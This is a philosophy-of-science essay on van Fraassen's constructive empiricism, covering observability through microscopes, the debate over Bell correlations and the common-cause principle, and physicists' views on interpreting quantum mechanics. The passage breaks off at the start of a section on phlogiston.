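A student who puts a drop of pond water under a light microscope may see a paramecium, a slipper-shaped, single-celled creature, swim past. Most people would say that she has observed a living thing, but according to van Fraassen, she has seen an image. She can accept everything biologists teach about paramecia and still be agnostic about whether there is one in the drop. He does not extend this agnosticism to a tree that she sees reflected in a lake.

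### Trees, rainbows and paramecia

Van Fraassen (2001), in *Constructive Empiricism Now*, suggests thinking of a microscope as an engine that makes new phenomena for us to see, as an electromagnet does when it pulls iron filings into curved lines. People usually think of a microscope as a window onto a hidden world, and some seventeenth-century enthusiasts expected it to show them atoms soon. Theories also have to fit the new phenomena that a microscope makes. Van Fraassen compares its images with reflections and rainbows to show what sort of phenomena they are.

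Suppose a woman stands by a lake with her eyes 2 metres above the water. Across the lake, 50 metres away, is a tree whose top is 18 metres above the water. Light leaves the surface at the same angle at which it arrives, so she sees the treetop's reflection at a point that divides the 50 metres in the ratio of the two heights:

distance to the reflection = 50 × 2 ÷ (2 + 18) = 5 metres

She can check this, because she can look at the tree as well as its reflection. If she moves back until the tree is 100 metres away, the reflection of its top will be 10 metres from her. Van Fraassen thinks these fixed relations between the tree, the reflection and the viewer entitle her to call the reflection a picture of the tree.

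A rainbow has a fixed geometry too, since it always appears about 42 degrees from the point opposite the sun. But two people standing apart see it against different parts of the cloud, and no solid arch could be in both places. So a rainbow is not a thing, although everyone can see it and a camera can record it. Van Fraassen calls reflections, mirages and rainbows "public hallucinations", to distinguish them from private ones such as after-images.

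The microscope image has something in common with both:

| | Tree in a lake | Rainbow | Paramecium in a microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can others see it and photograph it? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Could it be a picture of a real thing? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Can we compare it with the thing itself, using only our eyes? | Yes | There is no such thing | No |

The student cannot put the microscope aside and measure how the image relates to the paramecium, so she has to take that relation from the theory of optics. The woman by the lake could find out the corresponding relation by looking.

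Many philosophers feel that if we can treat an image as a picture of a real thing, we ought to. Van Fraassen's counterexample is the subatomic particle. For decades, experiments seemed to give indirect pictures of small, lasting, separate bodies. Later physics implied that the number of particles can be indefinite and can depend on how the observer is moving, which makes particles look more like rainbows. He says the earlier physicists were not irrational to believe in such bodies, but would not have been irrational to stay agnostic either.

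This is a good warning about electrons. It is less worrying for paramecia, because biologists have no rival theory in which paramecia are like rainbows. The example is also awkward for van Fraassen. The largest paramecia are about a third of a millimetre long, and someone with good eyes can see one as a moving speck. She could watch the speck and the microscope's projected image at the same time and see them change direction together, which is a rough version of the check at the lake. A bacterium would suit him better. He says he does not much mind if people reject his view of the light microscope, so long as they accept it for the electron microscope.

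### A grid too small to see

Ian Hacking's *Microscopes* makes the best-known case for believing what microscopes show. Hacking was impressed that biologists can inject fluid into exactly the part of a cell that they see in the image, which convinces them that the part is there. He was also impressed when different kinds of microscope produced matching images. An electron microscope shows dark spots in blood platelets, and a fluorescence microscope, which relies on quite different physics, shows spots in the same arrangement.

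Hacking's neatest example, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, is a machine that makes grids of one pattern in smaller and smaller sizes. Anyone can see that the large grids are right. The smallest are invisible to the naked eye, but a microscope shows the same pattern. Hacking says he knows that the image is accurate because "we made the grid to be just that way", and that he knows the machine works because a dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all show the pattern. He asks whether we can seriously regard this as a gigantic coincidence.

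Van Fraassen replies that when Hacking says "we made the grid to be that way", he assumes that the machine succeeded, which is what he has to prove. Van Fraassen adds that the argument from agreement depends on the assumption that persistent similarities must have a true explanation. He rejects that assumption for the same reason he rejects it for Perrin's measurements.

He is right that Hacking's wording assumes success, but Hacking could have argued more cautiously. Suppose a grandmother cannot make out a grid with gaps of 0.2 millimetres, but her grandson can. She describes the pattern through a magnifying glass, and he confirms every detail. The lens has passed a test beyond the limit of her sight. At 0.01 millimetres the boy can't see the pattern either, so nobody can confirm what the lens shows, although the machine and the laws of optics are the same as before.

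Van Fraassen doesn't claim that they have, only that someone who accepts the optics need not believe in the smaller grid. That is consistent, but it gives the sharpest-eyed child's eyesight an importance that is hard to justify. If the lens had always been right about larger grids, the grandmother had good reason to trust it before the boy spoke, and it is not clear why that reason should no longer hold for grids too small for even him to see. Van Fraassen can answer that a good record never *obliges* anyone to extrapolate, but then it doesn't oblige anyone to trust the lens about visible grids that nobody has checked yet, either.

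### Where to draw the line

The difficulty of saying where observation ends is older than constructive empiricism. In *The Ontological Status of Theoretical Entities* (1962), Maxwell pointed out that we can look at things through a window pane, spectacles, binoculars, a weak microscope and a strong one, and that there is no obvious point in this series where we stop observing them.

Van Fraassen agrees that "observable" is vague, but so are most useful words. "Bald" is vague, yet some people are clearly bald. He needs clear cases on both sides, and he counts light as clearly unobservable. The physicist Arthur Zajonc built a box through which a strong beam passes without striking the walls or anything inside. A person who looks in sees complete blackness until Zajonc moves an object into the beam, and then sees the object brightly lit. We see the things that light falls on but not the light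 itself. Aristotle thought that when a lamp makes things visible, the air changes its state and becomes transparent, and nothing travels from the lamp. Somebody could believe all the observable facts about lamps and shadows and still wonder whether Aristotle was right.

Muller (2004), in *Can a Constructive Empiricist Adopt the Concept of Observability?*, recommends that empiricists accept claims about borderline cases of observability without believing them. He compares this with courts that would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. An empiricist who follows this policy will sometimes stay neutral when she could have believed, but she will never believe in something unobservable by mistake.

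Dellsén argues in *Expanding the Empirical Realm* that if instruments show us only images, a man who puts on his glasses stops observing the objects in front of him, while a friend with good eyesight still observes them. This would be absurd, but van Fraassen can avoid it because the objects are observable as long as the friend can see them unaided, just as the moons of Jupiter are observable because an astronaut could see them from close by. The glasses therefore make no difference to what the man may believe. The problem returns only with instruments that show what nobody can see without one.

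Paul Churchland asked why distance should matter so much less than size. We can travel towards a moon but can't shrink ourselves to the size of a virus, and he thought this accident of human life could hardly justify treating the two so differently. Van Fraassen answers that if experience is our only source of information about the world, what we are able to experience should affect what we believe. He is not claiming that small things are less real than distant ones. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he later came to question the statement that experience is our only source of information.

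Churchland also imagined humanoids born with an electron microscope in place of the left eye. They would count viruses among the things they see. A human who puts her eye to an electron microscope is in much the same position, yet van Fraassen says she sees only an image. He replies that whether viruses are observable depends on whether we accept the humanoids as members of our community. If we do, viruses become observable to us, because "observable" means observable to our community. If we don't, the humanoids are to us only reliable indicators, like a human with a microscope attached.

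The reply is consistent, but it has a strange consequence. Whether a virologist who accepts her theory must believe in viruses would depend on whether we admitted the humanoids to our community, even if she had known for years exactly what they report. André Kukla thought van Fraassen should therefore close the community to newcomers, but van Fraassen allows that we might one day admit dolphins, extraterrestrials or the products of genetic engineering.

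One alternative is to give up the link with human senses. According to *Experience generalized*, experience has authority because an unbroken physical connection links the thing to the record of it, and instruments can now provide that connection without a human eye. This would account for how scientists treat a camera or a particle detector. But we learn which physical connections exist from physical theory, so a constructive empiricist would say that this view requires believing much of what is in dispute.

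### Does the student see the paramecium itself?

Paul Teller accepted van Fraassen's view of voltmeters and spectroscopes, because we have to interpret their readings. He thought light microscopes were different, because someone looking at a paramecium through one just sees the paramecium. She does not seem to see a picture first and then work out what it shows.

Van Fraassen replies that if we send the microscope's output to a projector, the student will soon agree that she is looking at an image on the wall. We can't conclude anything about the instrument by considering only one of these arrangements. He also distinguishes what happens to a person from the judgement that person immediately makes in response. If he trips over a marmot and takes it for a cat, it may feel exactly like tripping over a cat. Similarly, the student's immediate judgement that she sees a paramecium doesn't settle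 what is happening in the microscope.

That seems right, and it defeats the argument from how seeing feels. But immediate judgements can also go wrong without a microscope, and Marc Alspector-Kelly based his objection on this. He argued that when we look directly at a tree, we also assume a suitable relation between the tree, our visual experience and where we stand. So if the student sees only an image of the paramecium, the woman by the lake sees only an image of the tree too.

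Martin Kusch answers on van Fraassen's behalf that a rainbow is public and a camera can record it, but nobody can photograph a visual experience, so we have no good reason to believe in an inner picture between the woman and her tree. Van Fraassen has always denied that such pictures exist. He can say that the woman sees the tree itself and the student sees a public image, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this account of perception needs its own support.

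Another of Alspector-Kelly's arguments does not depend on inner pictures. If we learn from science what we can observe, we also learn from it that microscopes give reliable information through our eyes. Kusch replies that to trust the naked eye we need only a theory of the eye, but to trust a microscope we need a theory of the instrument as well. This gives a cautious person a reason to be more careful with microscopes, but it does not mean she should suspend belief in what they show, since an extra theory may be very well tested, as the theory of lenses is.

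### The circle, and a sharper version of it

Van Fraassen leaves it to science to discover what humans can observe. But to know whether a theory is empirically adequate, we must know which of its claims concern observable things. So a theory of vision helps set the standard by which we judge that same theory.

Van Fraassen argues that scientists could not make any theory they liked pass by choosing a convenient account of vision, because what our eyes can detect is a fact about us, whatever theory we hold. We still use accepted theories to find out what our eyes can detect. He and Bradley Monton say that nobody can avoid this, and that we should start from the best theory we have and correct it if experience goes against it. Realists are in the same position when they use optics to calibrate the instruments they use to test optics.

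Alan Musgrave's version of the circle is harder to escape. As Muller reconstructs it, the argument concerns an empiricist who believes no more than acceptance requires:

1. She accepts the wave theory of light, which implies that electrons are unobservable, because light bends round anything so small.
2. She believes only what the theory implies about observable things.
3. "Electrons are unobservable" is not about an observable thing.
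4. So she does not believe that electrons are unobservable.

If she can't believe that, how can she draw the line on which her whole view depends?

Van Fraassen's reply uses his definition of empirical adequacy. None of the theory's models has electrons among the parts that represent what can be observed. If electrons existed and were observable, some observable phenomena would not fit any of the models, and the theory would not be empirically adequate. The empiricist believes that it is adequate, so she can conclude that electrons are unobservable *if they exist*, and van Fraassen writes of this conclusion, "I think that is enough".

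Muller thinks a constructive empiricist ought to be able to believe outright that electrons are unobservable, because the line between observable and unobservable is supposed to mark an objective boundary between knowledge and useful fiction. Experiments alone can't justify that belief, since something people repeatedly try and fail to see may be unobservable or may not exist. Muller would therefore amend constructive empiricism so that whenever something fails a scientific test of observability, she may believe that it is unobservable while staying neutral about whether it exists. *The Deep Black Sea* (Muller 2005) proposes such a test.

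Muller and van Fraassen later replied that Musgrave treats a theory as a list of sentences to be sorted one by one into those to believe and those merely to accept, whereas constructive empiricists present a theory as a family of models. This reply probably does not remove the difficulty, because one can still ask what the empiricist believes about electrons, however she presents her theory.

Van Fraassen's original reply may be better than Muller allows. The empiricist needs the line between the observable and the unobservable to decide what to believe. If electrons either do not exist or exist but are unobservable, she has no observable electrons to form beliefs about, and she need not say which is true. If she wants to say more, she can accept Muller's amendment without giving up much.

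Michael Friedman raised a related worry. According to physics, a diamond is a vast number of carbon atoms, so anyone who believes in the diamond seems to believe in the atoms. Muller replies that the constructive empiricist believes in the diamond and merely accepts the statement that it consists of atoms. This works because one can believe that a thing exists without believing a theory of what it is made of, as people did with diamonds long before Dalton's atomic theory.

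James Ladyman objects to the word "would" in the definition of "observable", because van Fraassen holds that the truth of counterfactuals depends on the speaker. Van Fraassen and Monton reply that once we specify whose eyes we mean, ordinary facts about those eyes and the object determine whether it is observable. Ladyman answers that for an object nobody ever sees, such facts determine this only if nature has real laws, which van Fraassen does not believe in. Paul Dicken suggests that an empiricist could accept such counterfactuals without believing them, though her beliefs about what is observable would then rest on claims she does not believe.

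### Would sharper senses threaten success?

In a more recent objection, Dellsén distinguishes two ways the observable could expand. A community might admit newcomers with better senses, like Churchland's humanoids, or its existing members might improve their own. Suppose scientists could admit beings who perceive electromagnetic fields as easily as we see colours. A theory of electromagnetism that had been right about everything observable might turn out to be wrong about the fields. By van Fraassen's criterion, it would change from a success to a failure when the newcomers joined. So, other things being equal, scientists who want successful theories have a reason to keep the newcomers out.

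No scientist seems to worry about this. Dellsén says that if they did, we would expect them to spend money finding out exactly where the limits of observation lie, so as not to cross them. It also seems absurd to advise them to worry. Realists don't have this problem, because they never count a theory that is false about fields as a success.

An empiricist might say that changing the standard of success turns science into a different activity, so nobody can compare success before and after the change. Dellsén answers that a chess player who knows a stalemate will soon count as a win prepares for the new rules and does not care whether the game is still strictly chess. An empiricist could also give science a second aim, to make more things observable. Dellsén replies that realists can explain why science should have that aim, since it helps us find out the truth about everything, while a constructive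 empiricist adds it only to avoid the objection.

Van Fraassen's answer, in *Reply to the Conference Participants (2024)*, is partly that science can have other aims besides empirical adequacy, such as theories of wider scope. He also divides the newcomers' reports into four cases, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

| | The reports fit the theory | The reports conflict with the theory |
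|---|---|---|
| Our instruments can reproduce the reports | No harm to the theory | The instrument readings already showed that the theory was inadequate |
| Our instruments cannot reproduce them | No harm to the theory | We may decline to treat the reports as observations |

The two cases in which instruments can reproduce the reports are a good reply to Dellsén. A meter's reading is already observable, so the newcomers add no new threat. The bottom right-hand case is less convincing. The lack of confirmation from instruments is a fair reason to doubt a newcomer's report, but it applies equally when the report agrees with the theory. A community that raised the doubt only when the newcomers disagreed would be protecting its theory, which Dellsén said the view encourages.

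Gava (2024), in a reply also called *Expanding the Empirical Realm*, argues that an empirically adequate theory has to fit the output of every instrument, including those that nobody has invented yet. If a researcher puts a hornet's wing under a microscope and the image conflicts with her theory of how hornets fly, that theory was never empirically adequate. Gava mainly argues that scientists never know that a theory is empirically adequate, so they never know that they have a success to protect. If the mere possibility of success gave them a reason to avoid better senses, the possibility that a theory is true would give realists a reason to stop testing it, and nobody draws that conclusion.

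The comparison with realism is not exact, because further tests of a true theory waste money but cannot make it false. And anyone who fully accepts a theory believes that it is a success, so they have something to lose even if they don't know that it is one. So Dellsén's objection still holds for new senses that no instrument can match, but it has little bearing on actual science, where people extend what they can detect almost entirely by building instruments. Dellsén is unsure how serious the problem is, and wonders whether it would help to define empirical adequacy by what is observable to the community at any time, past or future. That would not quite remove the incentive to turn the newcomers away, because doing so would keep the fields from ever becoming observable.

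### Which explanations would have to be believed?

Suppose a doctor explains a patient's cough by saying that he has tuberculosis bacteria in his lungs. If observation ends with the naked eye, she can accept the germ theory of the disease and believe only in its observable side, such as stained images under the microscope, damaged lungs, and patients who recover when they take certain drugs. If looking through a light microscope counts as observing, accepting the theory requires her to believe in the bacteria as well. Each shift of the line turns some explanations that she may merely use into explanations that she must believe:

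| Where observation ends | Acceptance requires belief in | Belief remains optional in |
|---|---|---|
| Naked eye | The tower that explains a shadow | The bacteria that explain tuberculosis |
| Light microscope | The bacteria | The viruses that explain measles |
| Electron microscope | The viruses | The electron's energy levels, which explain the glow of hydrogen |

Perrin saw his grains of resin only through a microscope. On van Fraassen's strict line, the grains are therefore as unobservable as the molecules, and an agnostic needs to believe only that spots moved about in an image. If looking through a light microscope counts as observing, the jiggling of the grains is an observable fact, and only belief in the molecules is optional. Most people would probably find this second view a more natural place to start the argument about atoms.

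The best electron microscopes now produce images of single atoms. If those images count as observations too, a chemist who accepts her theory has to believe in atoms, and so has to believe at least part of Kekulé's explanation of why alcohol and ether differ. This may be why van Fraassen cares more about the electron microscope than the light microscope.

A theory's explanations stay the same wherever the line between observable and unobservable falls. A physicist today explains the pattern of iron filings around a magnet by appeal to a magnetic field. If Dellsén's newcomers joined her community and could see the field, she would give the same explanation, but she could no longer accept the theory without believing in the field.

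## Quantum correlations: when science declines to explain

Van Fraassen can resist Salmon's argument from Perrin's measurements only if science may leave some regularities unexplained. In *The Scientific Image* he wrote that a realist must assume every regularity in nature needs an explanation. Anyone who assumes this can never finish explaining, because each explanation introduces new regularities. Van Fraassen preferred to say that a regularity may be "merely a brute fact", whether or not something unobservable explains it.

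Chibeni (2008), in *Explanations in Microphysics*, objects that no realist seems to have made this unlimited demand for explanation. Realists keep looking for explanations, but they do not reject a theory because nobody can yet explain its basic laws. That seems right, and it makes the regress a weak argument. Van Fraassen's better argument comes from quantum mechanics, the physics of atoms and light, which predicts correlations that the usual kind of explanation cannot account for.

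### The common-cause principle

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach stated the usual kind of explanation precisely. Two events *A* and *B* are positively correlated if they occur together more often than they would by chance:

P(*A* and *B*) > P(*A*) × P(*B*)

Reichenbach's principle is that if neither event causes the other, an earlier event *C* caused both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle*, *C* must make *A* and *B* each more likely, and *A* and *B* must be independent once we take *C* into account:

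P(*A* and *B*, given *C*) = P(*A*, given *C*) × P(*B*, given *C*)

The same equation must hold for cases in which *C* did not happen. Reichenbach said that *C* then "screens off" *A* from *B*.

Smoking is a standard example. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of a population has smoked for decades. Of these people, 80% still smoke and 10% have lung cancer. In the other half, 10% have recently started smoking and 1% have lung cancer. Suppose also that within each half, cancer is independent of whether someone smokes now. Overall, 9% of current smokers have lung cancer, compared with about 2.6% of people who don't smoke now. But among people with a long history of smoking, the rate is 10% whether or not they still smoke, so the history accounts for the whole correlation between current smoking and cancer.

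Reichenbach wanted a principle compatible with quantum mechanics, in which single events may happen by chance, so he required causes only for correlations and did not require the cause *C* to make *A* certain. Salmon's argument for atoms relied on this principle. According to *Unification and Scientific Realism Revisited*, the argument is that if we must always find a common cause and nothing observable qualifies, we have to suppose there is an unobservable one.

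### Two detectors that always agree

In 1964 the physicist John Bell proved that some of the correlations quantum mechanics predicts cannot have a common cause of this kind. Another physicist, David Mermin, turned the proof into a puzzle that requires no physics. In *Quantum Mysteries for Anyone* (1981), he describes a box that sends out two particles in opposite directions, each towards its own detector. Each detector has a switch with three positions and flashes red or green when a particle arrives. Nothing connects the detectors, and the switches change at random from run to run. Over millions of runs, two patterns appear:

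- When both switches are at the same position, the lights always match.
- When the switches are at different positions, the lights match a quarter of the time.

A simple explanation of the perfect matching would be that the two particles in each pair carry the same instructions from the box, such as "red at position 1, red at 2, green at 3", or RRG for short. The instructions would have to give a colour for all three positions on every run, because the switches may not settle until after the particles have left the box.

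There are eight possible sets of instructions. The switches can differ in six equally likely ways: 12, 21, 13, 31, 23 and 32, where the first digit is one detector's position and the second is the other's. Counting the matches gives:

| Instructions | Settings at which the lights match | Share of the six |
|---|---|---|
| RRR or GGG | All | 1 |
| RRG or GGR | 12, 21 | 1/3 |
| RGR or GRG | 13, 31 | 1/3 |
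| GRR or RGG | 23, 32 | 1/3 |

So if the particles carried instructions, the lights would match at least a third of the time when the switches differ, whatever the mixture of instructions. They match only a quarter of the time, which means the particles cannot be carrying instructions.

Quantum mechanics gives the right figure. Physicists can use pairs of photons, with each detector measuring polarisation along one of three directions 120° apart. For suitably prepared pairs, the probability of a match is the squared cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is cos² 0° = 1 when the settings are the same and cos² 120° = 1/4 when they differ. In his 1985 essay *Is the Moon there when nobody looks?*, reprinted by *Physics Today* in 2025, Mermin counts all the runs together. Instructions would make the lights match at least 5/9 of the time, but they actually match 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/4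 = 1/2 of the time.

One might hope to save the common cause by making it less rigid, so that it only makes each colour more or less likely. Van Fraassen (1982), in *The Charybdis of Realism*, shows for a similar device that this does not help. Suppose both switches are at position 1. Given the common cause, one detector flashes red with probability *r* and the other with probability *s*. Since the common cause makes the flashes independent, the two ways of failing to match have these probabilities:

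red then green: *r*(1 − *s*)  green then red: (1 − *r*)*s*

The lights always match, so the probability of each mismatch must be zero. This requires *r* and *s* to be both 1 or both 0. The common cause therefore fixes the colour with certainty, just as an instruction would. Reichenbach had designed his principle to allow for chance, and van Fraassen doubts that he ever noticed this.

### The assumptions and the experiments

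Van Fraassen's version of the argument has three assumptions about the common cause:

- Causality: given the common cause and the switch positions, the two flashes are independent.
- Hidden locality: given the common cause, the position of one switch makes no difference to the light at the other detector.
- Hidden autonomy: the common cause does not depend on how the switches will be set.

Physicists call common causes of this sort hidden variables, because quantum mechanics does not include them. *Counterfactual restrictions and Bell's theorem* (2019) calls the other two assumptions "no superluminal interaction", meaning that nothing acts faster than light, and "statistical independence". Van Fraassen argues that all three are part of the idea of a common cause. If the far switch could affect the near light, the source alone would not account for the matching.

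In the early 1980s Alain Aspect and his colleagues at Orsay, near Paris, tested the predictions with pairs of photons from calcium atoms, using polarisation analysers up to 13 metres apart. In one experiment they switched the directions of measurement so quickly that no signal at the speed of light could have carried information about the setting on one side to the other in time. The results agreed with quantum mechanics.

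According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bell's Theorem*, every such experiment before 2015 had at least one of two loopholes. Either a signal could have passed between the two sides, or the detectors missed so many particles that the ones they caught might have been unrepresentative. In 2015 a group in Delft closed both loopholes at once with electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart. Groups in Vienna and Boulder, Colorado, did the same with photons and very efficient detectors.

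Hidden autonomy is harder to test. In 2018 Anton Zeilinger and colleagues used light from distant quasars to choose the measurement settings. The light had left the quasars billions of years earlier, so anything that correlated the particles with the settings would have had to act at least that long ago. No experiment can exclude a correlation set up at the beginning of the universe, but few physicists take that idea seriously.

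The matching lights cannot carry a message, because each detector flashes red and green at random whatever happens at the other, and the pattern appears only when someone compares the two records. Mermin quotes a letter in which the director of a Californian think tank wrongly told the US Defense Department that the effect might allow untappable communication with submarines.

### Van Fraassen's conclusion

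In van Fraassen's version of the story, two generals want to attack a common enemy at the same unpredictable moment. They set their detectors alike and agree to attack on the first signal. They can rely on the signals to match even though no common cause makes them match.

He uses this to argue that we can reasonably expect a regularity to continue without understanding what produces it. An example of Bertrand Russell's gives the opposing view some appeal. A man falling from the Empire State Building passes the twenty-seventh floor and says, "Well, so far so good." His experience so far is no guide, because he has ignored what is making him fall. Van Fraassen answers that the generals' expectation is reasonable because a well-supported theory predicts the correlation, whether or not the theory supplies a cause.

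In his view, looking for causes often leads to theories that fit the phenomena, but sometimes it doesn't, and that is "just the way the world is". So the demand for explanation does not override everything else, and a physicist can accept quantum mechanics as complete even though it includes a correlation without a common cause.

A later paper, *Science as Representation* (van Fraassen 2004), places this in a longer history. Physicists once thought a theory incomplete unless it showed how earlier events determine later ones. Quantum physicists gave up that requirement. Reichenbach's principle was a weaker replacement, but the violation of Bell's limit showed that physics had abandoned that too. Van Fraassen adds that members of the Copenhagen school, the circle around Niels Bohr, also rejected the requirement that physics show how the things we observe arise from the reality it describes.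 Quantum mechanics gives the probability of each measurement result, but there is no agreed account of how any one result comes about.

Van Fraassen has also compared the demand to explain the correlations with older questions that physicists stopped asking. Aristotle's followers wanted to know what force keeps a projectile moving after it leaves the hand, and later physicists dismissed the question. Chibeni reports that van Fraassen concluded in 1991 that "demands need not always be met". But the comparison is not very close. Physicists stopped asking what keeps a projectile moving because they had learnt to ask what changes its motion, and that question had good answers. It is less clear what should replace the question of why the lights match.

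Van Fraassen's own theory of explanation also makes his conclusion less dramatic than it sounds. Suppose someone asks why the lights matched rather than differed when the switches were at the same position. A physicist can say, "Because the source emitted an entangled pair", meaning two particles that share a single quantum state. This is a good answer by van Fraassen's standards, because accepted physics counts that state as relevant and the state strongly favours a match.

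The shared state is still not a common cause in Reichenbach's sense. Given that state, each light has an even chance of being red. If the flashes were independent, both would be red a quarter of the time, but when the settings are the same, both are red half the time. So quantum mechanics can answer the why-question, but it does not trace the match to anything that screens off one light from the other.

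### What realists can still explain

Allen Stairs replied to van Fraassen that realists need not decide in advance what kinds of explanation are acceptable. New theories can introduce new kinds of explanation, and we learn which ones work partly by doing science. Chibeni adds that even if these correlations had no explanation, realists could still point to the many phenomena that unobservable mechanisms explain.

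These replies protect realism but not Salmon's use of the common-cause principle. He can no longer say that every correlation *must* have a common cause, and therefore that atoms must be behind Perrin's results. He can say that molecules are a good explanation of those results and that no comparable explanation is available for the matching lights. This position is reasonable, but it relies on inference to the best explanation rather than on a general law about correlations.

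Realists can also choose an interpretation of quantum mechanics, which is an account of what the theory implies about the world. *What does quantum mechanics say about reality?* (Gibney, 2025) compares five interpretations and reports how many physicists favoured each in a survey by the journal *Nature*. Several of these interpretations differ about the wavefunction, the mathematical expression from which physicists calculate the probabilities of results.

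| Interpretation | How it treats the matching lights | Main cost | Favoured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | Particles have no settled colours before measurement | Leaves unclear what a measurement is | 36% |
| Information-based | A result changes what we know about the other particle | May give up on describing a reality independent of observers | 17% |
| Many worlds | Every matching pair of results occurs, each in its own world | A vast number of worlds, and unclear probabilities | 15% |
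| Pilot wave | A wave guides both particles and links them instantly | Hard to reconcile with relativity | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The shared wavefunction collapses by itself | Also hard to reconcile with relativity, and no experimental evidence for the collapse | 4% |

David Bohm published the pilot-wave theory in 1952. It gives up hidden locality, since what happens at one detector can depend on the setting of the other. In the usual version, nobody can control this influence, so it can't carry signals. Chibeni finds it puzzling that van Fraassen's main writings on these correlations ignore Bohm, because his theory is a working example of an explanation that Bell's result allows. Van Fraassen did mention it in 2004, as the most successful of several "reactionary" attempts to restore what physics had rejected. That comments on the motives behind the theory but gives no reason to think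 it false.

The many-worlds interpretation avoids Mermin's argument in another way. The argument depends on the assumption that each detector flashes only one colour on each run. If both colours occur, in different worlds, neither has to be determined in advance.

In the Nautilus interview *Why Science Should Stay Clear of Metaphysics*, van Fraassen points out that the Copenhagen, pilot-wave and many-worlds interpretations fit the same data. He thinks they go well beyond science, but says "the more interpretations the better" because comparing them gives us a deeper understanding of what is at stake.

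The number of explanations probably helps him more than the lack of a common cause does. A realist who wants to believe the best explanation must choose between the guiding wave of pilot-wave theory and countless worlds, and physicists who know the evidence equally well choose differently. Realists can hope that experiments will decide. Gibney reports that in 2025, physicists who measured how fast particles tunnel through barriers argued that the speed did not fit pilot-wave theory. But the main interpretations make broadly the same predictions, so experiments may not settle the choice for a long time.

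### How the demand for explanation led to Bell

The search for an explanation also produced the result that van Fraassen relies on. In 1935 Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen considered correlations like those of detectors with the same setting. They argued that the particles must have had the matching properties all along, and that quantum mechanics was incomplete because it left them out. Bohm's theory then showed Bell that one could add hidden variables if distant things could affect each other. Bell, who wrote that "correlations cry out for explanation", asked whether one could add them without such effects, and proved that one could not.

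Wolfgang Pauli, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, thought Einstein's question was as idle as asking how many angels can sit on the point of a needle. Each run reveals at most two of the three colours in a particle's instructions, so nobody could learn all three, and arguing about whether they exist seemed pointless. Bell showed that the question had observable consequences, which a physicist who dismissed it as Pauli did would not have found.

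This counts against anyone who would ban such questions, but van Fraassen doesn't ban them. He calls the common-cause principle a "tactical maxim", useful advice for building theories, and he can say, as he did to Feyerabend, that the search was worthwhile because it uncovered new observable facts. He can also reject the instructions. If a theory with local instructions conflicts with what the lights do, it is not empirically adequate, and so it is not true. An empiricist may therefore disbelieve in some unobservable things while remaining agnostic about many others.

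Einstein, though, was not looking for a new experiment. He wanted to know what the particles were like when nobody was measuring them.

### What physicists told *Nature*

For the centenary of quantum mechanics in 2025, *Nature* e-mailed a survey to more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved the theory. It also invited people at a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland to take part. It received 1,101 replies, most of them from physicists. Only around 7% responded, so the respondents may well have been more interested in these questions than their colleagues. The survey also grouped many worlds with a different view called consistent histories. *Nature* later said this was a mistake, though only three respondents wrote that they preferred consistent histories.

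No interpretation had a majority, and only 24% of respondents thought that their favourite was correct. The others considered it adequate, useful or the best they knew of. They disagreed about more specific questions too:

- 36% thought the wavefunction represents something real, at least in part, while 47% called it a mathematical tool and 8% a description of our beliefs about results.
- 39% thought that measuring one entangled particle really does act on the other at a distance.
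- 45% thought there is a boundary between the quantum world and the everyday one, and 45% thought there is not.

Some of the 39% may have meant only that a measurement instantly changes what we know, as one physicist suggested to Gibney. Even people who favoured the Copenhagen interpretation disagreed about the wavefunction, with 29% calling it real and 63% calling it information about probabilities. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the results down by career stage and found a range of views in every generation, so the disagreement seems unlikely to end when older physicists retire.

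These people use quantum mechanics to design lasers, computer chips and quantum computers, and their calculations give the same answers. This is good evidence that a theory can succeed without its users agreeing on what it implies about the world. Their practice also fits van Fraassen's account of acceptance, since most respondents work with the theory without being sure that any interpretation of it is correct.

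But they have not given up on finding one. Eighty-six percent said that attempts to interpret the mathematics in a physical or intuitive way are valuable, and only 2% said that quantum mechanics needs no interpretation. Three quarters expected a more complete theory to replace it one day. Most of them seem to accept quantum mechanics but still think an explanation is needed.

The case also differs from that of the chemists who doubted atoms. Meyer could suspend judgement on whether atoms existed because he knew roughly what it would mean for them to exist. A physicist who suspends judgement on quantum mechanics first has to ask what believing it would mean. Van Fraassen insists on reading theories literally, but physicists have several literal readings of this one, which differ about what exists. He can say that these physicists all accept the same theory, since they agree on its predictions,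 but a realist who says that quantum mechanics is true has to say which reading she means.

### Do its users understand the correlations?

A physicist who knows the cosine rule can predict how often the lights will match at any angle. They will match three quarters of the time when the polarisers are 30° apart, and never at 90°. She can also predict what will happen if someone blocks one photon, and explain why no set of instructions would produce the results. If understanding is an ability to predict and explain things correctly, as Dellsén holds, she understands the correlations well. She also understands why Einstein's explanation fails, which he didn't know in 1935.

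Many people will feel that she still doesn't understand why the lights match. The physicist Richard Feynman, whom Mermin quotes, admitted that quantum mechanics still made him nervous. He could not define the real problem, so he suspected that there was none, but he was not sure. We can't determine from the cosine rule whether the feeling is only a habit formed by everyday objects, which do carry their properties around with them, or a sign that something is missing.

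For Khalifa, understanding is knowledge of an explanation. The physicist may have some of that knowledge, because she knows that the source emits entangled pairs and that such pairs give matching results. But she does not know what happens to the second photon when she measures the first. A supporter of the pilot wave and a supporter of many worlds give answers that cannot both be true. If understanding requires a true account of what happens between the source and the detectors, at least one of them does not understand why the lights match, although both can predict exactly how often they will.

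## Phlogiston and Newtonian gravity: can a false theory explain?

If only true theories explain, most theories scientists have used explained nothing. Two superseded theories show how much depends on how a theory is false. Phlogiston theory was wrong about what happens in a fire. Newton's theory of gravity is accurate enough that engineers still use it to plan spaceflights. Since 1915, however, physicists have had a better theory, which gives a different account of what gravity is.

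### What phlogiston explained

The German chemist Georg Stahl developed phlogiston theory early in the eighteenth century. He held that metals and everything that burns contain a substance called phlogiston, which burning releases. Many metals crumble into a dull powder, called a calx, when heated strongly in air. Stahl thought the calx was what remained of the metal once the phlogiston had gone. Charcoal burns away almost completely, so on this theory it must be rich in phlogiston, which would explain why heating a calx with charcoal gives back the shiny metal.

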